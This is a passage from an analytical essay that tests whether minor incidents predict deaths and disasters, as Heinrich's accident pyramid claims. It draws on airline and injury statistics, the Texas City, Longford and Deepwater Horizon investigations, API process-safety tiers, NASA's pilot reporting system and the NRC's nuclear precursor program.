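where $a_f/a$ is the average share and $a$ is the weight of that average. If $a$ is 100, a firm with two accidents and no deaths gets an estimate only 2% below the average. Thousands of small firms would therefore appear to have almost the same severity mix, whatever their real risks. This is a sensible way to estimate rates from sparse data, but it favours the pyramid when the question is whether the mix differs. The 28 months of data make the problem worse, because most of the firms can't have had any deaths in that time.

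### Airlines and states

The airline evidence points the other way. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They measured the risk of death as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die:

$$Q = \frac{V}{N}$$

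$N$ is the number of flights, and $V$ is the sum of the proportions of passengers killed on each one. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to $V$, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. This avoids treating a full aircraft as more dangerous than a half-empty one.

They then correlated $Q$ with each airline's rate of nonfatal events. If such events were a good guide to deaths, the correlations should have been positive. All four were negative:

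| Nonfatal events per 100,000 departures | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents | −0.34 |

Airlines that had serious nonfatal accidents more often had a somewhat lower death risk, and this negative correlation was strongest for the events that most resembled fatal crashes. Barnett and Wang concluded that nonfatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety.

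The best reason for doubt comes from their own article, which also covers the large airlines that had national networks before deregulation. These airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million flights between 1987 and 1996, and USAir accounted for more than half of the total $V$. Yet if all of them had been equally safe, there would still have been an 11% chance that the unluckiest did as badly as USAir. USAir's risk had been about five times lower than that of the others in the previous decade and was about five times higher in this one, which looks more like luck than a change in how safely it flew.

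If the airlines' real risks hardly differed, nothing could have predicted which of them would have the deaths, not even incident rates that measured risk well. This group, US airlines with revenues above a billion dollars, also had only about ten members. With ten, a correlation has to be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be significant, so −0.34 could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence against ranking major American airlines by incidents, but we can learn little from it about places where the risks really differ, such as mines.

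Comparisons between US states also show an inverse relation. Loud cites two studies from 2012 in which states with lower overall injury rates in construction had higher death rates. Yorio and colleagues describe a similar result from Mendeloff and Burns (2013). Taken at face value, this would be worse for Heinrich's law than no correlation, because a falling injury rate would be a sign of a higher death rate.

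Differences in reporting could easily produce this result. A dangerous state might have 4 deaths and 8,000 injuries among its builders, while a safer state of the same size has 2 deaths and 4,000 injuries. These true figures fit the strong version. But if employers record a quarter of the injuries in the first state and three quarters in the second, the official figures will be 2,000 and 3,000, and the more dangerous state will seem to have fewer injuries. The death counts will barely change, since deaths are hard to hide. Real reporting gaps may be narrower than this, but a plausible gap could still reverse a modest relation.

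### Do injuries and deaths fall together?

Managers want to know whether deaths fall as minor injuries fall, and trends over time bear more directly on that question. Manuele uses figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects data on American workers' compensation claims. The frequency of claims fell by 54.7% between 1991 and 2008. The decline was steepest for cheap claims. Between 1999 and 2003, claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims below $2,000, and claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much.

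If the cheapest claims had fallen by 35%, for instance, the most expensive ones would have fallen by about 7%. That contradicts the idea Manuele set out to refute, that severe injuries decline in equal proportion. It is still consistent with a smaller decline in severe injuries, because the expensive claims fell too. He also quotes a 2004 bulletin from DNV, a risk-management organisation, which goes further, claiming that managing small incidents well leaves the major accident rate unchanged or slightly higher. The quoted passage gives no figures.

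The cost of a claim is also only a rough measure of severity. The council adjusted its figures to 2003 dollars, but if medical prices rose faster than general inflation, the same broken leg could move from a cheaper class to a more expensive one. That would make severe injuries seem to decline more slowly than they did. Employers may also have found it easier to avoid reporting small claims than large ones. The council compared lost-time claims, all of which belong in the top layer of Heinrich's own triangle.

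National figures show a similar gap for deaths. According to Marshall, nonfatal accidents in the United States fell by 51% over about 15 years and fatal ones by 25.5%, so the ratio of fatal to nonfatal accidents rose by about half. Petersen and Roos's much older figures showed a gap of similar size. Loud wrote in 2016 that the death rate had been roughly flat for years while injury rates dropped significantly, and that the 4,679 deaths in 2014 were the most since 2011.

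The gap is too consistent to dismiss, but its causes are hard to identify. Machines have taken over many jobs that used to cause cuts and strains. Employers may leave more minor injuries unrecorded than they once did. The American death count also includes many road crashes, which factory safety programmes can do little to prevent. In the hazard-class model, any of these factors would make injuries fall faster than deaths even if Heinrich's law held in every workplace.

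Trends are even weaker evidence for the law. Any two things that decline for 15 years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. So the decline in both injuries and deaths can't show that one fell because of the other, or that a country could have predicted next year's deaths from this year's minor injuries.

Incident and death rates that move in opposite directions can also mislead. Major US airlines reported incidents and accidents at twice the rate in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, while their passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Barnett and Wang cite this as evidence that incidents don't track mortality. But the rate counts only what airlines reported, and airlines that take safety more seriously may well report more incidents.

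Saloniemi and Oksanen found that the fatality rate in Finnish construction rose when building activity fell. Yorio and colleagues cite this study among those in which pushing low injury numbers towards zero made deaths more likely, perhaps because staff learned to hide problems. The Finnish data can't show that pressure to report low numbers was responsible, because they don't include the causes of the accidents. As a small country, Finland also has few construction deaths in any year, so a handful more or fewer can change the rate considerably.

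### Pooling, reporting and delay

Some of the disagreement comes from which workplaces the researchers pooled. Pooling gravel pits with underground mines probably strengthened the link between incidents and deaths, because underground mines are likely to have more of both. Pooling can also reverse the link. The packing plant in the first section had far more minor injuries than the roofing firm but far fewer major ones, so in a study of many such plants and roofing firms, more minor injuries would predict fewer major ones. Marshall and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing economic sectors separately, but a sector like construction still includes both roofers and carpet layers.

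Reporting can also change in response to a death. Yorio and colleagues tested whether deaths predicted later near misses, and found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death. They suggest that the death made people more willing to report. Some mines may also have had bad roofs throughout, which would cause both the death and the later rock falls. If the increase did come from better reporting, a rise in reported near misses could mean either that a mine had become more dangerous or that its staff had become more alert.

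The choice of delay matters too. Yorio and Moore compared each year with the next because that interval suited the data, not because of any theory of accidents. When they tried shorter delays, such as a month, there were so many zeros in the data that the effects disappeared. But a study with a one-year delay will tend to miss dangers that act much faster or slower. A cracked roof may come down the same afternoon, while cuts in maintenance may take five years to cause a death.

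A year also gives managers time to act. Yorio and colleagues describe research by Lingard and colleagues (2017) on a large infrastructure project, where injury rates predicted later changes in the number of safety talks, audits and observations of workers. If actions like these work, they weaken the statistical link between minor incidents and deaths. A mine that reports every small rock fall and bolts the roof after each one could have many near misses and no deaths. The mine would count against the prediction claim in studies like these, even though the near misses had helped its managers prevent a death.

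## Disasters at sites with low injury rates

The statistical studies mostly concern accidents that kill one or two people. Industrial explosions that kill many people are too rare to analyse this way, but official investigators reconstruct them in detail, including what managers measured and what warnings they had beforehand. Some of the best-known disasters happened at sites where low injury rates had reassured managers.

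Investigators of these disasters distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant. It depends partly on controlling corrosion and keeping alarms and relief valves working, and someone watching people work may never notice problems with these.

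### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling while the tower was filling, and the high-level alarm failed. When the 52-metre tower overflowed, the pressure opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid into an old drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The disaster killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers and injured another 180 people.

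In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" recordable injury rate to BP's head of refining and marketing. The same rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003–04. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". Two days earlier, the site's safety planners warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

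The planners had good reason to worry, because three workers had died at Texas City in 2004 and 23 over the previous 30 years. The site still had few recorded injuries. BP counted a death as one case in its injury rate, the same as a cut that needed stitches, so the rate could improve in a year with several deaths.

BP's vice-president for refining safety told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high, which left less attention for rare catastrophes.

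Like Heinrich, managers at the refinery blamed most injuries on unsafe acts. In a 2001 presentation, they put the share at 90% and asked more workers to join the behavioural safety programme. By 2004 the programme was producing 48,000 observations a year, but few covered process safety. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

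The drum and stack that failed in 2005 had already had eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Two involved fires, and six released vapour that formed a cloud at or near ground level and could have exploded if ignited. The first, in February 1994, closely resembled the 2005 disaster. Operators overfilled another tower in the same unit while a faulty gauge showed the wrong level, and three relief valves opened. BP and Amoco, the previous owner, investigated at most three of the eight incidents (the investigation report gives inconsistent figures). BP recorded five as environmental releases, and the other three were not in any BP database.

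Smaller deviations were routine. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups and stayed there for over an hour in nearly half of them. The control system stored these readings, but BP had set no upper limit for the liquid level in the tower, and nobody had switched on the feature that would have reported deviations to managers.

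These events closely resemble Heinrich's triangle. Many startups with too much liquid ended harmlessly, a few incidents at the same stack released vapour or caught fire, and one killed 15 people. Heinrich's reasoning would have helped BP if managers had applied it to this tower and stack instead of to injuries across the refinery.

Manuele claims that company records rarely show earlier incidents similar to a serious one. BP's incident databases alone would have largely supported this. Investigators found the pattern of similar incidents only because they also went through old reports and five years of control-system data.

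Others had seen the broader danger. A 2002 study for BP counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases at the refinery in two years and raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", even though it rated the refinery's personal safety performance as excellent. In August 2004, the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that the site accounted for over 90% of BP's refining losses from process accidents so far that year, and that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

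At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined safety management at all five of BP's American refineries rather than the causes of the explosion. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the causes, reached a similar conclusion. It considers injury rates useful for tracking frequent, minor incidents, but "not a good indicator of process safety performance".

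BP should have learned this before the Texas City disaster. After three serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, three senior BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article on the lessons. They wrote that days away from work are a poor guide to process safety.

### Longford and the Deepwater Horizon

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins had described the same mistake in *Lessons from Longford* (2000), his book about the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria. Two workers died, and much of the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks. Esso had an excellent record on lost-time injuries, and Hopkins argued that the company's attention to them had left it complacent about major hazards. About a month before the explosion, part of the plant had become dangerously cold, much as it did on the day of the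 disaster. Nobody reported it, because staff were used to reporting injuries rather than process upsets.

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, had an even more striking record. When its well blew out on 20 April 2010 and killed 11 people, the crew had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, and visiting executives had congratulated them that day. Luck is unlikely to explain such a record. With about 120 people on board working 12-hour shifts, seven years come to roughly 3.7 million hours. At a rate of one lost-time injury per million hours, the chance of having none would be

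$$e^{-3.7} \approx 2.5\%.$$

So the crew had probably become good at avoiding everyday injuries, unless they had become good at not recording them.

The warnings concerned control of the well. Six weeks earlier, fluid from the surrounding rock had entered the well, and the crew took about half an hour to notice. On the day of the disaster, a test of the well's seal gave abnormal pressure readings, which the crew and BP's supervisors explained away. The US presidential commission on the spill also described a near miss on another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, four months before. The crew there had also relied on a successful pressure test, and gas came up the well while they were replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater. They shut the well in. Transocean drew up lessons, but they didn't reach the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

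The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had concentrated on injury rates rather than on the wider hazards of drilling, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*. One of its investigators saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. BP's own inquiry, which Manuele quotes, blamed a series of mechanical failures, human judgements and design decisions rather than any single act, so it is hard to say how much the attention to injury rates contributed. At Texas City an executive described how the injury rate had affected a decision, whereas the evidence for the rig is mostly that it had a good injury record and poor well control at the same time.

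### Warnings that hurt nobody

All three disasters had precursors, but they differed from the minor injuries the companies were counting. An overfilled tower or an unnoticed flow into a well usually hurts nobody, so it doesn't affect the injury rate.

Counting all process incidents together would have only partly solved the problem. The Baker Panel noted that process accidents often have unrelated causes, so past accidents are of limited use in predicting the next one. A leak from a corroded pipe, for example, is little guide to whether a tower has a faulty gauge. The relevant incidents at Texas City were a narrower class, in which an overfilled tower sent liquid into the open stack.

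The cases also offer some evidence that bad management does not always affect minor and major accidents alike. At Texas City, the injury rate improved while equipment deteriorated under the same managers. Leaks and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety actions that the refinery completed fell from 95% to 79%. The process safety manager linked this fall to a 2003 decision to remove the measure from the bonus formula. Managers can evidently improve one kind of safety while neglecting the other, especially if only one affects their pay.

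However, some of the recorded improvement in injuries may not have been real. In their 2005 plan, the site's safety staff listed the risk that people were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". If workers hid injuries, personal safety may have been getting worse as well. The recorded injury rate would still have misled BP, but the case would no longer be an example of the two kinds of safety moving in opposite directions.

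### A pyramid for process safety

The Baker Panel wanted companies to use both lagging indicators, which count failures after they happen, and leading indicators, which check whether safeguards are in order. Its recommendations, as SafetyNow's *Oil Safety Culture Lessons from the BP Disaster* reproduces them, included one that BP help develop a common set for refineries and chemical plants. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published such a set in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Its Recommended Practice 754 keeps the shape of Heinrich's triangle but changes what goes into it:

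| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with grave consequences, such as a death, a lost-time injury or a costly fire, and large releases of dangerous substances | The Texas City explosion |
| 2 | Smaller releases, or releases with milder consequences | A leak that burns a worker, who needs treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Challenges to the safety systems | A tower filled above its safe limit, or a relief valve that opens |
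| 4 | Weaknesses in operating discipline and management | An overdue inspection |

This pyramid includes an overfilled tower, even if nothing escapes, but not a worker's fall down the stairs, however bad the injury. The practice sets common definitions for Tiers 1 and 2 so that companies can compare their results, but leaves each site to choose its own measures for Tiers 3 and 4.

For comparisons, companies usually divide the number of Tier 1 or Tier 2 events by hours worked, as they do with injuries. Hours worked are an odd measure of exposure for leaks. If a refinery brings in a thousand contractors to repaint its tanks, its rate will fall even though its pipes are in the same condition.

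The argument for the lower tiers comes mainly from engineering. A relief valve opens because something has already gone wrong, and if the next safeguard also fails, a release will follow. This is a good reason to investigate the event, but it doesn't show that a plant with twice as many such events will have twice as many explosions. The Baker Panel itself warned that leading indicators are "not absolutely predictive".

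BP's figures from before the explosion allow a rough check of process safety measures, with mixed results. The rise in leaks at Texas City was a warning. But overdue inspections, a typical Tier 4 measure, fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, which would have looked like progress. Part of that fall may come from changes in what the refinery counted. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue inspections for those years, yet the panel's consultants later found several vessels and many pipes past their inspection dates. Tier 4 measures can therefore mislead managers, as injury rates can.

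A proper test would follow many plants for years, as Yorio and Moore did with mines, and check whether events in the lower tiers predict later events in the upper ones. This would be difficult for Tiers 3 and 4, because sites measure different things. Tiers 1 and 2 are easier to compare, but a link between them would be limited evidence. Some Tier 2 events differ from Tier 1 events only in how much of a substance escaped, so leaky plants should have more of both. And since most Tier 1 events are much less severe than Texas City, a measure that predicts them may not predict the worst disasters.

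### The sites that did not explode

Investigators choose these cases because a disaster happened. The cases can show that warnings came before the disaster, but not how often the same warnings appear without a disaster following. Suppose 5 of 100 refineries exploded, and all 5 had faulty gauges and repeated upsets. If only 10 of the 100 had these problems, half of those 10 exploded, and the warnings were very useful. If 95 had them, only 1 in 19 of those exploded, and the warnings barely distinguished the dangerous refineries from the rest. An investigator who examines only the 5 explosions would find the same evidence in both situations.

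Some of the warnings seem to have been common within BP. In early 2004 its auditors reviewed reports on 35 parts of the company and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. The Baker Panel found complacency about serious process risks at all five of BP's American refineries. Either finding would look like an explanation after an explosion, but beforehand it would have given BP's executives no reason to worry about Texas City in particular.

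The same selection affects the injury rates. If 90 refineries had low injury rates and a 2% risk of a disaster each decade, and 10 had high injury rates and a 6% risk, we would expect 1.8 disasters per decade in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Three-quarters of all disasters would then happen at sites with low injury rates, even though the risk was three times as high at the other sites. Disasters at sites with low injury rates are therefore compatible with the weak version of the prediction claim, but even one is enough to refute the belief that a low injury rate alone shows that a plant is safe.

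Teaching narrows the selection of cases further, because students rarely hear about a refinery that had few injuries and ignored several upsets but did not explode. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) quotes an earlier report that counts Texas City among the few incidents "so iconic and impactful" that everyone in the chemical industry should know them.

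BP's four other refineries come closest to providing the missing comparison. Toledo had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as Carson, which had the next most. Texas City had far more, 607 in the year before its explosion, but it was also a much larger refinery. Leaks may therefore have distinguished Texas City from the others better than the findings about leadership did, but five refineries are too few to establish that. A fire at Toledo killed two workers in 2022, but after 17 years it is hard to call the 2005 leaks a warning of it.

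## What near-miss reporting can and cannot do

BP had eight serious incidents at the Texas City stack before the explosion and never recognised the pattern. Many industries run near-miss reporting programmes so that someone will notice such a pattern before a major accident. Advocates of these programmes often cite Heinrich's ratio, but most of what the programmes do doesn't depend on it.

Tjerk van der Schaaf, who worked with Wright on the railway studies, identified three goals of near-miss systems in industry and transport with his colleagues. They appear in the Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a report on American health care:

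- Modelling: learning how small failures grow into near misses and sometimes into harm, and how people stop them.
- Trending: counting the causes of many near misses to see which are most common and how that changes.
- Alertness: reminding people of a danger when accidents have become too rare to do so.

One well-described event can be enough for modelling. If a patient refuses a tablet because it looks unfamiliar, the hospital can find out how the wrong tablet reached the ward and what stopped the mistake. A good story can also keep people alert, however common or rare such events are. Only trending, which tracks the number of near misses over time, needs a stable ratio of near misses to accidents. A hospital that takes a drop in near misses as a sign of less danger is assuming that each error is still as likely as before to end in harm.

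That assumption often fails, because near-miss records contain the errors that people caught. The Institute of Medicine describes a study of medication errors in which modest overdoses were more likely to harm patients than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. Suppose a hospital's doctors prescribe 100 massive overdoses and 100 modest ones, and nurses catch 95 of the massive ones but only 40 of the modest ones. The near-miss records would make massive overdoses look like the bigger problem, although 60 patients receive a modest overdose and only 5 a massive one. If better checks then catch 80 of the modest overdoses, the near misses recorded for them will double, while the number that reach patients falls from 60 to 20.

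In the real study, near misses and harmful errors had a similar underlying cause, which was that staff didn't know enough about the drugs. So the hospital could have learned what to fix from the near misses, even though their number would have been misleading.

### How pilots report close calls

The best-known reporting programme began after a crash that followed a similar near miss. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 and air traffic control misunderstood each other on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

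The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, as the pilots' association AOPA recounts. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the information, presumably because the FAA could also punish the people who sent it. The union wanted NASA to do it, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding since April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

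1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, dispatcher or member of the cabin crew sends in a report of something unsafe. Nobody has to report.
2. If the person broke a rule, the FAA may still record the violation but won't fine them or suspend their licence. To qualify, they must have broken the rule by accident, reported it within 10 days and had no violation on record in the previous five years. The offer doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence.
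3. Two analysts read each report within five working days and group reports of the same event. They may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original.
4. NASA sends alerts to whoever can fix the problem, and publishes excerpts in a monthly newsletter called *Callback*. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

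By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In one case from 2023, a chart for pilots and a chart for controllers showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After the alert, an FAA official replied that the agency should have the charts corrected by October. A single report was enough to reveal this hazard, without an estimate of how many such mistakes lead to a collision.

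### Why more reports may not mean more danger

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, about 22 times as many. Flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The expected number of reports depends on three things:

$$R = E \times h \times q$$

The number of reports is $E \times h \times q$, where $E$ is the number of flights, $h$ is the number of close calls per flight, and $q$ is the share of close calls that people report. Suppose an airline has 100,000 flights and 1,000 close calls a year, and staff report 10% of them. The next year, with the same number of flights, close calls fall to 700, but staff trust the airline more and report 30%. Reports rise from 100 to 210. An executive who looked only at the reports would think close calls had more than doubled, when they had fallen by 30%.

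A fall in reports can be just as misleading. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, no doubt mainly because the pandemic grounded so many flights. People may also stop reporting when they no longer feel safe doing so. In a 2000 review, *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*, Barach and Small note that reports have dropped noticeably when trust in the aviation system weakened. A badly run airline could therefore have fewer near misses on file than a well-run one.

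Dividing by flights corrects for $E$ but not for $q$. The offer of protection also affects which events people report, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more to gain from reporting than one who noticed a badly lit taxiway. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often treat the database as statistically valid when it isn't.

An airline can estimate $q$ better with a second source. British Airways, for example, has had both a reporting programme and flight data recorder monitoring. If the recorders show 200 approaches that were too fast and pilots reported 20 of them, $q$ is 10% for that type of event. The next year, the airline can check whether the number of fast approaches or the reporting rate has changed. This doesn't work for events that leave no trace in the recorder, such as a misunderstanding that the crew corrected in time.

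### Weighing near misses instead of counting them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. The programme estimates how close events at nuclear power plants came to causing core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down. Plants have to report such events, so the programme depends less on people's willingness to come forward than ASRS does.

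The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page distinguishes two calculations. If something has actually disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage given what happened:

$$\text{CCDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{the event and any failures that came with it})$$

If an inspector finds a faulty pump before anyone needed it, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted:

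$$\Delta\text{CDP} = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{fault}) - P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{no fault})$$

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts a degraded condition as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The threshold for disturbances is higher at some plants. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 or more and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or more.

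To get these values, analysts work out which safeguards were still available and how likely each was to fail. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a plant while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. Core damage would require the other generator to fail (5%), a steam-driven pump to fail (5%) and the crew not to restore power in time (20%). With these invented figures, the probability is

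$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. With both generators available, it would be 1 in 40,000. The storm hurts nobody in either case, but the first event is 20 times as serious. (Multiplying like this works only if the failures are independent. A flood could disable both generators at once, and a good analysis has to allow for that.)

Most reports turn out to be minor. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Analysts screened out 141, examined the other 24 and found nine precursors among them. They identified a tenth through an inspection.

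The differences between precursors are large too. In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered cracked nozzles and severe damage to the steel head of the reactor vessel. Later that year, the plant also found that debris could clog its emergency sump and that its high-pressure injection pumps might not work properly. None of this had hurt anyone. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) reports the NRC's final estimate that these faults together had raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000.

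Hunter and Marksberry (2004), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, list eight other precursors from the same fiscal year with calculated values:

| Precursors in fiscal year 2002 | Added probability of core damage | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | 6,000 in a million | 81% |
| Point Beach, two reactors | 700 in a million each | 19% |
| Six others combined | 52 in a million | 0.7% |

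Davis-Besse carried more than 100 times the combined risk of the six others, even though those six would make up two-thirds of a simple count. The pattern was similar in the decade to 2024, when two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried as much risk as 67 of the others.

Counting can also give the wrong trend. Between 1993 and 2004, the least serious precursors became more frequent, while those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 became rarer. Reyes attributes the increase to three precursors from the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and 20 that appeared because the NRC had begun to analyse more kinds of event.

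The published values allow a rough check of the method. Hunter and Marksberry list 34 significant precursors since 1969, including the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which has a value of 1 because it did damage the core. The values for the other 33 add up to about 0.5. If the estimates are right, events like these would cause about half a core-damage accident on average, and one occurred. One accident can't confirm the method, but it would be surprising if the estimates were 100 times too high or too low.

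Three events from the 1970s contribute nearly three-quarters of that 0.5. The largest, with a value of 0.2, was a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. Another, with a value of 0.07, happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977, when a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. Eighteen months later, a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling. Davis-Besse is a clear case of a near miss that could have prepared operators for a later accident, but the NRC did not calculate the 0.07 until after Three Mile Island.

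Six of the 34 events happened at Davis-Besse. The country has roughly 100 reactors, so each would have had about a third of an event if they were spread evenly, and chance is an unlikely explanation for six. Serious precursors may therefore be a reasonable guide to which plants have problems, even if a count of all incidents is not.

The main weakness of the method is that analysts have to know how an accident could happen. About 20% of the precursors from 1994 to 2002, including the damage at Davis-Besse, involved events or failures that the plant's risk assessment hadn't explicitly included. Even for known dangers, the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between events whose values differ by less than a factor of about three.

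### When a near miss reassures people

Near misses keep people alert only if people treat them as warnings. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, found that many people take them as reassurance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on when a dust storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on than the others, even though both groups had the same information about the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the earlier escapes made the same odds feel less dangerous.

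Outside the laboratory, becoming more confident after a lucky escape can be rational, because people rarely know the odds. Suppose a driver thinks that a storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of damaging the rover, and considers both equally likely. That averages 25%. If the rover survives three storms, Bayes' rule lowers the average to

$$\frac{0.9^3 \times 0.1 + 0.6^3 \times 0.4}{0.9^3 + 0.6^3} \approx 17\%.$$

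But 17% is still a high risk, and in the experiment the participants already knew the odds, so the escapes gave them no reason to change their minds.

Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one who failed. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for taking risks that happened to turn out well.

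People's response to a near miss seems to depend a lot on how they learn of it. In experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) distinguished near misses that look like a disaster that didn't happen from those that look like one that almost did. People became less inclined to protect themselves from the next storm when an earlier one had simply left a house undamaged. This effect disappeared or reversed when the story made it obvious how close the damage had come.

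These were mostly hypothetical choices with no consequences for the participants. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for the same pattern in the records of US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, so that permanent differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

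This fits the experiments, but another explanation is possible. Near misses that don't look dangerous may often really be less dangerous, in which case airlines had less to learn from them. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need an independent estimate, like the NRC's, of how badly each event could have ended.

The studies still suggest that reporting programmes could easily improve by stating how close an incident came to being an accident. A newsletter that says a crew "landed safely after a misunderstanding" may reassure its readers. If the aircraft was 30 seconds from hitting a mountain, it would be more useful to say so.

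### Do the programmes prevent serious harm?

There is little good evidence that near-miss reporting prevents deaths. Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine and interviewed people who ran them. Many directors thought their systems saved money and changed behaviour, and experts described dangers that reports had helped to control. These people know their industries well, but they have a stake in the answer, and this evidence includes no comparison with similar organisations that had no reporting system.

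The Institute of Medicine adds that some health care managers think each decision to report makes staff a little more committed to safety, and that they care most about this indirect benefit. This is plausible, but the evidence is again mainly managers' impressions.

ASRS is hard to evaluate because it covers the whole country and began when much else was changing. After the crash of TWA 514, for example, the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Fewer aircraft have since hit mountains, but the national figures can't show how much ASRS contributed. The corrected charts are better evidence because the corrections can be traced to reports.

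Some companies have compared injuries before and after they encouraged reporting. Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke (1999) described how lost-time injuries at the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro fell as near-miss reports increased. This is encouraging, but managers who start to take reporting seriously usually make other improvements too, and those may explain some of the fall. The result also creates a problem for anyone who uses near misses to predict accidents, because a company that urges its staff to report more can't treat each additional report as a sign of danger.

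Researchers have tested behaviour-based programmes more carefully, but they usually haven't measured the effect on serious harm. In a well-known 1978 study, Judi Komaki and colleagues observed workers in two departments of a bakery and gave them feedback on how safely they worked. Safe behaviour rose from 70% to 96% of observations in one department and from 78% to 99% in the other, then fell back to about its old level when the feedback stopped. This reversal, together with the different start dates in the two departments, is strong evidence that the feedback caused the change. But the study measured behaviour in a workplace with few deadly hazards, so it doesn't show whether feedback prevents serious harm.

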